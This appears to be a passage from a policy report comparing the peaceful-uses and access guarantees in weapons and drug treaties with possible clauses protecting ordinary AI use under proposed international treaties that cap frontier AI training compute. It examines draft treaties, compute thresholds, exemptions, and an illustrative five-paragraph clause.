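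### Why the clauses bind treaty bodies more than exporters

Suppose Germany wanted every international sale of hydrogen fluoride to require OPCW approval. Germany would need other members' votes, and Iran could object under the no-further-measures rule. A large majority might outvote Iran, as one outvoted Russia in 2018, but Germany would first have to persuade enough members to support the proposal.

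A German official can stop a German company from selling hydrogen fluoride to Iran by refusing it a licence. The official's authority comes from German and European law, not the CWC, and neither the OPCW nor Iran has to agree. The Iranian buyer cannot appeal to the OPCW. Iran could complain to the other parties, but many of them belong to the Australia Group.

A treaty body has only the powers its members give it, so it usually can't act where the treaty is silent, whereas a state may refuse to sell its goods unless it has promised otherwise. To restrain exporters as well as the treaty body, drafters would have to prohibit specific export controls explicitly and give a refused buyer a forum to challenge them. In 1992 the exporters were among the states the CWC most needed as members, and they accepted only the word "incompatible".

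## Do the guarantees deliver access, and do they help weapons programmes?

Importing states never got a forum for challenging refused exports, but many did get reactors, training and laboratory equipment. Many developing countries say this help falls short of what the treaties promise, while some American specialists say it has brought states closer to the bomb. For the first complaint, there are budgets and project counts but little evidence of what would have happened without the clauses. Researchers have tested the second with data covering most of the world's countries since the 1950s. Their studies give more reason to worry about help with nuclear fuel than about help with power stations, though none proves that the help caused a state to seek a bomb.

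### What the IAEA and the OPCW provide

The IAEA runs the largest aid scheme connected with any of the three treaties. Its technical cooperation programme began in 1958 with small projects, each providing a single instrument, course or fellowship. In the early 1970s developing states demanded more aid to balance the inspections the agency had taken on under the NPT. Spending rose from $1.4 million in 1962 to over $36 million in 1985, after adjusting for inflation. In 2010 the agency spent $114 million on 890 projects, which included 222 training courses and 1,838 fellowships and scientific visits. It now works in about 150 countries and territories.

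Most of this money has little to do with nuclear fuel. In 2010 nuclear safety took 18.4 per cent of project spending, health and medicine 17.9 per cent and agriculture 14 per cent. Fuel-cycle projects took less than 6 per cent, or about $6.6 million. The whole programme came to roughly a million dollars for each of more than a hundred countries, whereas a large power reactor costs several billion. A country that wants nuclear electricity has to buy a reactor from a commercial supplier.

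Nuclear reactors have spread widely. By 2020, 30 countries were running 442 power reactors, and 53 countries had research reactors. The technology for making fuel has spread less widely. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) counted 31 countries with nuclear power but only 12 that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. All but one of the 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In the 1970s the United States opposed planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In every case it stopped all or part of the sale or got stricter safeguards.

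These figures do not show that Article IV delivered the reactors. The United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, more than a decade before the NPT, and India has bought reactors without ever joining the treaty. Suppliers wanted customers and allies, and would probably have sold reactors without the clause. There is a stronger case for crediting the clause with some of the IAEA's aid, since developing states demanded more aid as a counterweight to NPT inspections. But counts of courses and fellowships do not measure how many patients a new radiotherapy unit treats, or whether the trainees went home to work in it.

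The OPCW's programmes under Article XI are smaller. Since 2000 the OPCW has brought a few dozen chemists and engineers a year, mostly from developing countries, to Europe for several weeks of training and a placement in a chemical plant. It also pays for research projects and laboratory courses, and in 2023 it opened a training and research centre near The Hague. Cooperation and assistance take roughly a tenth of its regular budget. These programmes help participants, but they cannot make up for a supplier's refusal to ship a reagent or a reactor vessel.

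### Why low refusal rates prove little

Exporting governments often answer complaints about licensing by saying they refuse few applications. The US Commerce Department, which licenses most American dual-use exports, has in recent years refused roughly 1 to 3 per cent of applications. It has returned about another 10 per cent without a decision, sometimes because the exporter did not need a licence. These totals cover everything from machine tools to computer chips. No one publishes a comparable international figure for chemical and biological goods. The Australia Group's members share their refusals with one another confidentially, and Brockmann lists calls for more transparency among the problems the group faces.

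A low refusal rate can understate how much trade export controls prevent, because it covers only the sales for which someone applied for a licence. Suppose buyers in one country place 1,000 orders. Sellers turn away 200 because their lawyers expect a refusal or because the paperwork would cost more than the profit. They apply for licences for the other 800, and officials refuse 16. The refusal rate is 2 per cent, but the controls have stopped 216 orders, or almost 22 per cent. An overall rate can also conceal a much higher rate for some countries. If nine-tenths of applications are for trusted countries and officials approve them all, an overall refusal rate of 2 per cent means that they refuse a fifth of the rest.

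Missing applications can also make controls look worse than they are. Some of the discouraged buyers will be the ones the controls exist to stop, and others will find another supplier. Sometimes no one applies because no one wants the goods. Sokolski points out that no state has ever applied for the peaceful nuclear explosions offered under Article V of the NPT. Conventional explosives were cheaper once the cost of clearing up radioactive debris was included.

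A researcher could measure the lost trade by asking sellers which orders they had turned away. A researcher could also compare how trade in a chemical changed after governments put it on a control list with how trade changed over the same period in a similar chemical that they left off. Refusal rates cannot replace either method, whichever side quotes them.

### Morphine under the 1961 drug convention

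Like the weapons treaties, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 combines control with a promise of access. Governments agreed to confine opioids to medical and scientific use, and recognised in the preamble that they must make "adequate provision" for patients in pain. Each year, every government sends the International Narcotics Control Board an estimate of how much morphine and other controlled drugs its country will need. Imports must stay within the estimate, and every shipment needs a permit from both the importing and exporting countries. The board does not impose a ration, because a government can raise its estimate during the year, but a health ministry that asks for too little creates a shortage.

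The promise has largely gone unmet in poor countries. A commission set up by the medical journal the Lancet reported in 2017 that the world distributed 298.5 tonnes of opioids a year, measured as the equivalent weight of morphine, and that low-income countries received 0.1 tonne. The World Health Organization later found that median morphine consumption in high-income countries in 2021 was 63 times that in low-income ones.

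Poverty explains part of the gap, but little of that is due to the price of morphine, which is cheap and long out of patent. The Lancet commission calculated that covering the world's unmet need would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices rich countries pay. Poor countries more often lack clinics and doctors trained to prescribe opioids.

India's experience shows that control rules can reduce medical access even when poverty is not the cause. In 1985 India passed a drug law with long mandatory prison sentences, and hospitals then needed several licences to obtain one supply of morphine. By 1997 medical use of morphine had fallen by about 97 per cent. Neither poverty nor trade controls can explain the fall, because India was growing richer and was a leading producer of legal opium. The convention required India to control opioids, but Indian legislators chose much stricter rules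 than it required and did not substantially ease them until 2014.

Uganda has done better under the same convention. It lets specially trained nurses prescribe morphine, and the government supplies liquid morphine free. The Lancet commission estimated that Uganda met about 11 per cent of its patients' need, while Nigeria, a richer country, met 0.2 per cent. Uganda changed its prescribing rules while also training staff and paying for the drug, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule change.

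In both countries, national policy mattered more than the treaty's promise. An official who lets morphine reach drug dealers can expect blame, but few people will trace an untreated patient's pain to a cautious regulator. Export-licensing officials have similar reasons to refuse a doubtful sale. Importing countries are also in a weaker position than Indian patients were, because India's parliament could correct its own law, while a laboratory in Cuba has no say in the policies of the countries that refuse to supply it.

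### Civilian agreements and the temptation to build a bomb

The opposite complaint is that peaceful nuclear help spreads weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) makes the best-known statistical case for this. It draws on more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another civilian nuclear technology, materials or know-how. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat.

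The proposed explanation is that a country with trained physicists and a working reactor needs less time and money to build a weapon than one starting from nothing. When a neighbour becomes threatening, leaders who would otherwise have dismissed a weapon as too expensive may decide to pursue one. Fuhrmann found this effect even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist and urged suppliers to reconsider their willingness to provide nuclear assistance.

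India is the standard example of peaceful nuclear assistance helping a weapons programme. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

Four other scholars responded to Fuhrmann's article in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had studied a much narrower kind of help: bomb designs, fissile material, and assistance with enrichment or reprocessing plants. He identified only 12 recipients and found, unsurprisingly, that they were more likely to acquire weapons. Fuhrmann's claim about ordinary civilian help matters more for Article IV but is harder to prove.

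### IAEA projects on nuclear fuel

In 2014 two political scientists studied the IAEA's own aid, which earlier researchers had mostly left out. They counted each country's active projects on uranium mining, fuel production and reactors each year from 1972 to 2000, and compared the counts with a list of countries that had weapons programmes. They excluded projects on nuclear waste, which they thought less useful for building a bomb.

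The average country had 0.7 of these projects in a given year. According to their model, a rise to 4.1 projects increased an average country's chance of having a weapons programme more than fivefold, from 0.14 to 0.75 per cent. For a country with Iran's characteristics in 2000, a similar rise increased the chance by 12 percentage points. The link remained after the researchers allowed for the country's other IAEA projects and whether it generated nuclear electricity, so general enthusiasm for nuclear technology does not easily explain it.

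They also interviewed former IAEA officials. One former inspector told them that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources the agency's aid had helped to develop. If he was right, the aid contributed directly to a bomb, but the claim rests on one unnamed witness. Retired officials said that until 2005 the safeguards department had reviewed projects only after they were approved. American auditors found that only 3 per cent of the 1,565 projects the US government had flagged as possible risks between 1998 and 2006 had come with any description beyond a title.

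The small sums involved are a reason for caution about the statistical result. A few million dollars a year, spread over many countries, can hardly have changed the cost of a weapons programme much. The researchers reply that training and contacts with suppliers matter more than money. That is plausible, but a government may also ask for help with uranium because it is already considering weapons.

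### Power stations as cover and as constraint

Miller compared countries with and without nuclear power reactors in each year from 1954 to 2000. In a given year, 0.17 per cent of countries with an operating reactor started a weapons programme, against 0.25 per cent of the others. When he also counted reactors under construction, the countries with reactors had the higher rate, at 0.51 per cent against 0.20 per cent.

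Countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build in any case. When Miller controlled for this, the difference shrank sharply. In seven of his nine models, countries with energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. In one model, a reactor running or under construction raised the odds by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

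Of the countries that sought nuclear weapons after 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. North Korea is in the second group because it never completed a power reactor. Moving it to the first would change the success rates from 44 and 38 per cent to 50 and 29 per cent, so the size of the difference depends on how one country is classified.

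Miller offers two reasons why energy programmes don't lead to more bombs, and the first is that they attract attention. A power programme gives foreign intelligence services something to watch, even if it also gives the state an innocent excuse for buying dangerous equipment, as critics of Article IV argue. Miller examined 60 declassified American assessments of 15 weapons programmes. Analysts underestimated the programme in 15 per cent of cases where the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and in 52 per cent of cases where it did not. They were not much more accurate about the countries with reactors, because they overestimated the programme in 48 per cent of those cases. Still, a government that fears a bomb is more likely to act than one that has noticed nothing. The United States had sanctions on weapons-seekers with energy programmes in 29 per cent of years, and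 on those without in 9 per cent.

In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. It judged that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to become capable of making a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead pursued enrichment in secret, and benefited from the CIA's expectation that it would need a reactor.

The second reason is that a country with power stations has more to lose. At a 1977 meeting about American demands on Taiwan's nuclear programme, most Taiwanese officials said that Taiwan had to accept them, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat. Both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though Washington had also threatened to withdraw military protection. Miller concedes that friendly governments are easy cases for his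 argument, since they were already inclined to listen to the United States.

### Did the help come first?

All these studies face a selection problem. A government that wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, so help and weapons programmes would be correlated even if the help had no effect. Suppose leaders decide privately in 1970 to seek a weapon, obtain a research reactor in 1971 and begin recognisable weapons work in 1974. In the data, the reactor comes three years before the weapons programme and looks like its cause.

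From the late 1940s, Swedish officials designed the country's civilian nuclear programme partly to lay the ground for a bomb. But by the 1960s Sweden relied on American heavy water and was turning to reactors that needed American enriched uranium, which came with inspections. This dependence was one of several reasons Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb. A researcher who saw only that Sweden had reactors and considered a bomb would miss both the military motive for the civilian programme and its later role in discouraging a bomb.

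Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a companion article based on the same agreements, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) found very little support for the idea that non-proliferation norms determine who gets help. Strategic interests, such as a wish to strengthen allies, explained it better. A dangerous neighbour could therefore explain both why an ally gets more help and why it might want a bomb.

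States that already want weapons may seek out nuclear aid, so researchers usually check whether the aid came before the weapons programme. The 2014 study of IAEA aid did this most thoroughly. Fuel projects predicted the start of a weapons programme one year later and, more weakly, three years later. They also predicted the continuation of existing programmes one year later, but not three years later. The two researchers concluded that the aid probably encouraged some states to start programmes, while states that already had programmes sought it out. The first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a government can plan a bomb for more than three years before outsiders would say its programme began.

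### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Help measured | Years | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian agreements between two countries | 1950–2000 | Starting a weapons programme; getting the bomb | Both more likely |
| IAEA aid study (2014) | Active IAEA projects on fuel and reactors | 1972–2000 | Having a weapons programme, with separate tests of starting and continuing | More likely |
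| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | 1954–2000 | Starting a weapons programme; getting the bomb | No clear effect |

Much of the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller comes from what they count. Fuhrmann's data include agreements on research, on training, and on power stations that were never built. Miller left out research reactors because he wanted to know what a power programme adds. He notes that more than twenty countries signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) also appear in his table of countries that sought weapons without an energy programme. Depending on when they signed, these five can count as recipients of civilian help in Fuhrmann's study and as countries without nuclear energy in Miller's. Both findings could be right, since broad nuclear cooperation may make a weapons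 programme more likely even if power stations add nothing.

The disagreement between Fuhrmann and the study of IAEA aid is harder to explain. When the study's two researchers analysed both kinds of help together, agreements between countries no longer had a significant effect. However, their data began in 1972, after several countries had already started weapons programmes and shortly before suppliers tightened their rules. Fuhrmann also added up agreements over time, so a training agreement from 1958 still counted in full decades later, whereas the two researchers counted only current projects. Their main result stayed the same when they also tried an annual count of agreements, so the difference in period is the likelier explanation.

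All the results rest on few events. Miller's percentages imply that only 15 weapons programmes began in his data, four of them in countries with a power reactor running or under construction. One of the four was Iran, whose reactor project had stalled when its weapons work began. Without Iran, the weak association between power reactors and weapons programmes in his simplest model becomes weaker still. With so few cases, finding no effect does not prove that there is none, although Miller replies that his estimates were mostly small and negative, whereas the conventional view predicts positive ones.

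None of the studies tests Article IV itself. The four countries that built weapons alongside an energy programme were France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. None belonged to the NPT at the time, so they got their civilian technology without the treaty's guarantee. Iraq, Libya and Syria sought weapons as members of the treaty, but none had a power reactor.

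## What would a clause protecting ordinary AI use say?

The existing peaceful-uses clauses protect reactors, vaccine plants and chemical works, and none mentions AI. Researchers have drafted several treaties to restrict frontier AI, and most of the drafts leave some AI work unrestricted. None appears to copy NPT Article IV. Instead, the drafts rely on limits on computing power, exemptions that officials may grant, and general statements about sharing benefits.

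### Who wants a guarantee

Developing states want access to the technology. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build up their use of AI. It covers only non-military AI and calls for training, technical help and a "non-discriminatory business environment". The Assembly's resolutions on peaceful uses, the third of which it adopted that December, call for access to technology in general.

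Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A clause limiting an authority's powers would meet part of this objection, but could not satisfy a government that opposes having an authority at all.

The US government is less opposed to controls on AI when it imposes them itself. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review. In June, the administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic, a leading AI company, to remove two models from public access. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end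 of the month. The controls were aimed at two frontier models, but they affected Legion LegalTech, which is not a frontier developer, enough that it went to court.

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might eventually need an agency like the IAEA. They wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, and they wanted individual countries, not the agency, to decide what an AI may say.

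By June 2026 some in the industry were asking for more regulation of the leading developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. A draft bill in Congress would require twice-yearly audits of the largest frontier developers but would still exempt everyone else.

These groups need different clauses. Developing states would gain most from a duty to cooperate and a limit on trade restrictions. The United States would care more about a rule against measures beyond those the treaty provides for, and developers about a savings clause that clearly states which uses it protects.

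### Free zones below a computing limit

OpenAI's leaders wanted the boundary to depend on what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they would also prefer a boundary based on abilities, but point out that no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft agreement therefore uses a training-compute threshold.

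Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and anyone could carry out smaller ones "without oversight or approval". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits.

In 2025, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 and would take around a week to perform 10²² operations. Under either draft, an owner could keep at most 16 such chips in a cluster outside a monitored facility. Most businesses that adapt an existing model would stay well below the limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per model parameter for each word or word fragment of text. Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million fragments would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/200 of the limit.

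A more ambitious but still ordinary project could exceed it. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi trains scan-reading software on 16 chips for three weeks, using about 3 × 10²² operations. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and approve the run in writing, and either government could refuse permission. The hospital would also have to submit its code and give the authority's staff supervised access to its training data, which might include patient records, though inspectors could not take the data away.

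The book's treaty is more lenient on this point. If the authority did not respond within 30 days, that would count as approval. The authority could extend the period as often as it liked, but a state could appeal excessive delays to the director or the executive council.

How much a threshold protects depends on where it is set. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list proposals for international thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶. The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below both the European and American thresholds, but the MIRI draft would ban training another model on that scale.

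Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, a "conditional AI safety treaty", would let national AI safety institutes choose the threshold, revise it and possibly add other measures of risk. Developers above the threshold would face audits, and governments would have to pause a project if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. The treaty only implies that development below the threshold would be left alone. Cloud providers would still have to report how much computing their customers used, so a small company renting chips could appear in official records even if it stayed far below the threshold.

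### Exemptions for particular uses

Both MIRI's draft and the book's would let the authority exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. An exemption could allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs below that level. The Nairobi hospital could have an easier time if the authority had already exempted medical software.

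Neither treaty would give a right to an exemption. In the book's treaty, the director-general would have to consider the activity safe and two-thirds of a 15-member council would have to agree, so six members could block the exemption. In MIRI's version, the director-general would decide, but the United States and China, the council's initial members, would each have a veto.

The two texts differ more on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A limit on computation alone would soon stop working, so both drafts also restrict research. The book's Article VIII covers improvements in how developers create frontier models, including improvements that make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It has no exception for medicine or any other application. An engineer who found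 a more efficient way to train scan-reading software could come under the restriction if frontier developers used the same kind of method.

The MIRI draft restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Application-specific research, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general abilities. This is the closest either draft comes to a peaceful-uses clause, but researchers cannot always tell in advance which work will qualify. For example, Google's engineers first presented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, as a method for machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation required for training by a factor of about seven.

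Encouraging applied research also does not lift the limits on training. The authority's research division could change what counts as restricted work, subject to the council's control.

### Running models that already exist

Most people who use AI never train a model. They use one that a company has already trained, which developers call inference. Scher and colleagues want this to continue, and expect people to keep using existing versions of services such as ChatGPT. But large services run in data centres that the authority would monitor continuously. If the authority could not rule out misuse of the chips, their owner would have to switch them off. The right to run a service would therefore depend on the quality of the inspectors' technology, even if the operator had done nothing wrong.

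Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would go much further. It would prohibit possessing and using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as developing them. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that figure by mid-2025. Unless governments raised the limit, a school that used one of these models to mark homework would violate the treaty, even if it had never trained a model itself.

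In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when governments should relax a cap like the one in the MIRI draft. He assumes they would probably allow unrestricted use of systems at least as powerful as today's, but he does not propose a rule to guarantee it.

### What kind of protection each proposal gives

The two longest drafts also have a preamble "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI. Scher and colleagues modelled theirs on the NPT's preamble, which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. A preamble can help a lawyer interpret an unclear article, but it does not grant permission or provide a service. Both drafts allow only treaty members to do supervised AI work and own potentially dangerous chips, so access is partly a reward for joining.

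Miotti's treaty would require states to work in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. Its savings clause, Article XI, protects regulators by providing that nothing in the treaty "affects the right of any State" to regulate systems below the thresholds. The NPT uses almost the same wording to protect states that want to *use* a technology. Miotti's clause would leave a government free to impose stricter rules on the hospital, but it would not protect the hospital from the authority.

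Finke would protect states through time limits and a right to withdraw. His agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when development could safely resume. If the parties could not then agree on the conditions for resuming, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. These terms would give governments some bargaining power, but a company harmed in the second year would have to wait or persuade its government to withdraw.

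| Proposal | What it leaves free | Form of protection | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Training below 10²² FLOP; exempted activities | Threshold, discretionary exemption and preamble | The director-general for 30 days, then a council majority |
| Scher and colleagues | The same, plus application-specific research | Threshold, exemptions and preamble | The director-general for 30 days, then the United States and China together |
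| Miotti | Development below 10²¹ FLOP, unless the system is otherwise "highly dangerous" | Threshold, with a general duty to share benefits | A future agency |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Development below a threshold still to be set | Implied threshold | AI safety institutes |
| Finke | Use of systems like today's, by assumption | Time limit and withdrawal | The parties, when the term ends |

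None of these proposals gives a user of ordinary AI a right that a court could enforce. The book's treaty comes closest, because it allows appeals against delay, but only states could bring them, and officials of the same authority would decide them.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana offers a model for an enforceable right. In April 2025 it passed the first American "right to compute" law, which protects access to computing and limits how the state may restrict it. *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, by the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that favours such laws, quotes the law's test for new AI rules, which must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest in public health or safety. The law also requires some safety measures, including a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review.

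American judges use similar language for laws that restrict basic constitutional rights. The burden is on the government to justify the restriction. Suppose Montana required a licence for all AI training because someone might use AI to attack the power grid. Protecting the grid is a compelling interest, but the state would struggle to explain why a university's snowfall model needed a licence. A rule covering only systems that could plausibly help an attacker would be more likely to be upheld.

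Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina were considering similar bills in early 2026. Some New Hampshire legislators also wanted to put the right in the state constitution, where a later legislature could not repeal it by an ordinary vote. The draft bill in Congress would instead protect developers by suspending, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The suspension would block even regulation that a state could justify, which Montana's test allows.

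Montana's law can't restrain Congress, let alone an international authority, but treaty drafters could still borrow its test. They would need to list the interests that count as compelling, because an authority that could act for any reason of "safety" would pass the test too easily. They would also need to name someone to judge whether a measure was narrow enough.

### Peaceful purposes or everything below a threshold?

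The NPT protects nuclear work done for peaceful purposes. An AI treaty could also protect work based on its purpose, or it could protect all work that uses less than a set amount of compute. These two rules would often protect different work, as these examples show for a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Activity | Clause protecting "peaceful purposes" | Clause protecting everything below the threshold |
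|---|---|---|
| A bank trains a small fraud detector | Protected | Protected |
| A criminal gang adapts a small model to write scam messages | Not protected | Protected from the authority, but not from the police |
| A drug company uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that designs medicines | Protected | Not protected without an exemption |
| A company trains the largest general-purpose model yet, to do office work | Protected | Not protected |

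The last example shows the main problem with a purpose test. Nearly every frontier developer has a peaceful purpose, so a clause that protected peaceful AI would protect most of what the authority was meant to restrict. Intention matters with enriched uranium because a state has to decide to turn it into a bomb. But Scher and colleagues fear that a company could create superintelligence by accident while trying to build something useful, and good intentions would not make that any safer.

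Under both their draft and the book's, the developer's purpose therefore doesn't matter. If someone exceeds the training limits without permission, the authority "shall" assume the aim was superintelligence. A drug company could not defend itself by proving it only wanted to design medicines. It would have to get an exemption before exceeding the limits.

A threshold is easier to check and would spare small users the arguments about intent that have surrounded uranium enrichment. But it measures danger poorly. If computing needs keep falling threefold a year, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now will take 10²² in a little over four years. It would then fall within the free zone of the MIRI draft, unless the authority had shrunk the zone by then. A threshold also does not protect a large model with a narrow and harmless use, such as forecasting the weather.

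The CWC's definition of a weapon combines purpose with quantity, and an AI clause could do the same. It could protect everything below the threshold, whatever its purpose, and allow exemptions above it for specific uses that the developer can show are safe. The existing drafts come close to this, but they leave both the threshold and the exemptions to the authority's discretion.

### An illustrative clause

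The following clause is an illustration written for this report, and no government or organisation has proposed it. Its five paragraphs correspond to the five kinds of provision in the weapons treaties.

> 1. Nothing in this Treaty affects the freedom of any Party, or of people and companies within its jurisdiction, to build, run or adapt AI systems below the thresholds in Annex A, whatever their purpose. Each Party may still regulate these activities under its own law.
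> 2. The Authority shall verify compliance in the way that least burdens these activities and collect only the information it needs.
> 3. Every year, each Party listed in Annex B shall offer the computing time stated there to Parties that comply with this Treaty and request the time for these activities.
> 4. No Party shall restrict the supply of chips, models or computing services to another Party for these activities, unless it gives the buyer written evidence of a likely breach of this Treaty.
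> 5. The Authority shall take only measures that this Treaty expressly provides for, and no Party shall cite this Treaty as grounds for any other measure.

The first sentence of paragraph 1 is a savings clause based on NPT Article IV.1, but it replaces "peaceful purposes" with a number and mentions running and adapting systems as well as building them. Annex A would need a separate entry for models that companies trained before the treaty. Otherwise the school with the homework marker would be no better off than under Miotti's treaty.

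The second sentence comes from Miotti's savings clause for regulators. It leaves the police to deal with the scam-writing gang and lets each country decide what chatbots may say. It also lets a government ban its citizens from using AI, and only a domestic law like Montana's could prevent such a ban.

Paragraph 2 is a non-hampering clause with a stricter standard than the existing ones. Governments could compare one inspection method with another instead of deciding how much hampering is too much. Suppose inspectors want to switch off a data centre that serves hospitals because they suspect it could also train a banned model. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, slow cables between chips prevent large-scale training but still let the chips answer users' questions. If slower cables would give the inspectors enough assurance, paragraph 2 would require them to try that first. The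 limit on information follows the IAEA's 1971 model agreement.

Paragraph 3 states a duty to cooperate that is specific enough to be broken. Unlike NPT Article IV, it would name the donors and the amounts, in Annex B. Rich states would therefore be more likely to delete this paragraph than any other. They refused a duty to supply nuclear energy aid in 1968, and few would want to promise scarce computing time to competitors.

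Paragraph 4 covers trade restrictions. Under the book's treaty, the authority would normally approve chip sales between members, but a government could still stop its own companies from selling. Paragraph 4 would bind that government, and would conflict with US controls on chip exports to China. It also requires evidence to justify a restriction, because buyers of biological equipment complain that governments refuse licences without explanation. An exporting government whose evidence came from spies would dislike disclosing it.

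Paragraph 5 is a no-further-measures rule. The CWC's version binds only states, so this one names the authority as well. It would be tempting to give the authority new tasks. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before they lift the restrictions. Under paragraph 5, the authority could not start regulating how companies hire or dismiss workers, although governments could still keep the training limits longer because of unemployment.

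The word "expressly" also has a drawback. If developers learned to train a dangerous model across thousands of clusters, each too small for the treaty to cover, the authority could not inspect those clusters until its members gave it that power.

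## Would such a clause keep a frontier AI authority within its mandate?

A clause protecting ordinary AI use could be too weak to keep the authority's controls from reaching hospitals, schools and small companies, or so strong that developers use it to build the systems the authority exists to prevent. No such authority has operated, so claims about how a clause would work, unless attributed to a named source, are inferences from draft treaties, older treaties and measurements of AI progress.

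### The limits of a peaceful-purposes clause

A clause copied from NPT Article IV.1 to protect AI development "for peaceful purposes" would also protect most frontier training, since nearly every developer has a peaceful purpose. Negotiators would therefore have to attach a condition to the clause.

The NPT protects peaceful nuclear work that is "in conformity with Articles I and II". Those articles ban nuclear explosives, so a great deal of civilian work remains protected. The MIRI draft, however, bans large training runs whatever their purpose. A right to peaceful AI that had to conform to that ban would cover only the runs the treaty already allowed.

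Such a clause would still have one use. If the authority tried to stop a run below the limit for violating the "spirit" of the treaty, the developer's government could reply that the clause forbids reading extra bans into the text. But that reply would fail if the authority could lower the limit itself. Lowering it from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations would remove the protection from every run in between without breaking the clause. The clause's protection therefore depends on the rules for changing the limit.

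Drafters could try to protect safe AI instead of peaceful AI, but no one can yet test reliably for safety. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has said tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may be harmless too, because a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

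With evidence this uncertain, the burden of proof would decide most disputes. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and a co-author want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". A company spending a fortune on one training run could reasonably provide this, but a rural clinic could not. A treaty could require developers to prove safety above the threshold and the authority to prove danger below it.

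### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected nuclear treaties as a model for AI altogether, arguing that inspections like the IAEA's would fail. Nuclear inspectors can find tiny traces of the materials a bomb requires, but AI requires no comparable material. It is "essentially software-based and general-purpose", and open models make it even harder to contain. Afina and Lewis preferred that regulators oversee the release of AI products, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and that an international panel collect evidence, as one does for climate change.

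Supporters of computing limits reply that AI does need something physical, namely chips. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Most AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres.

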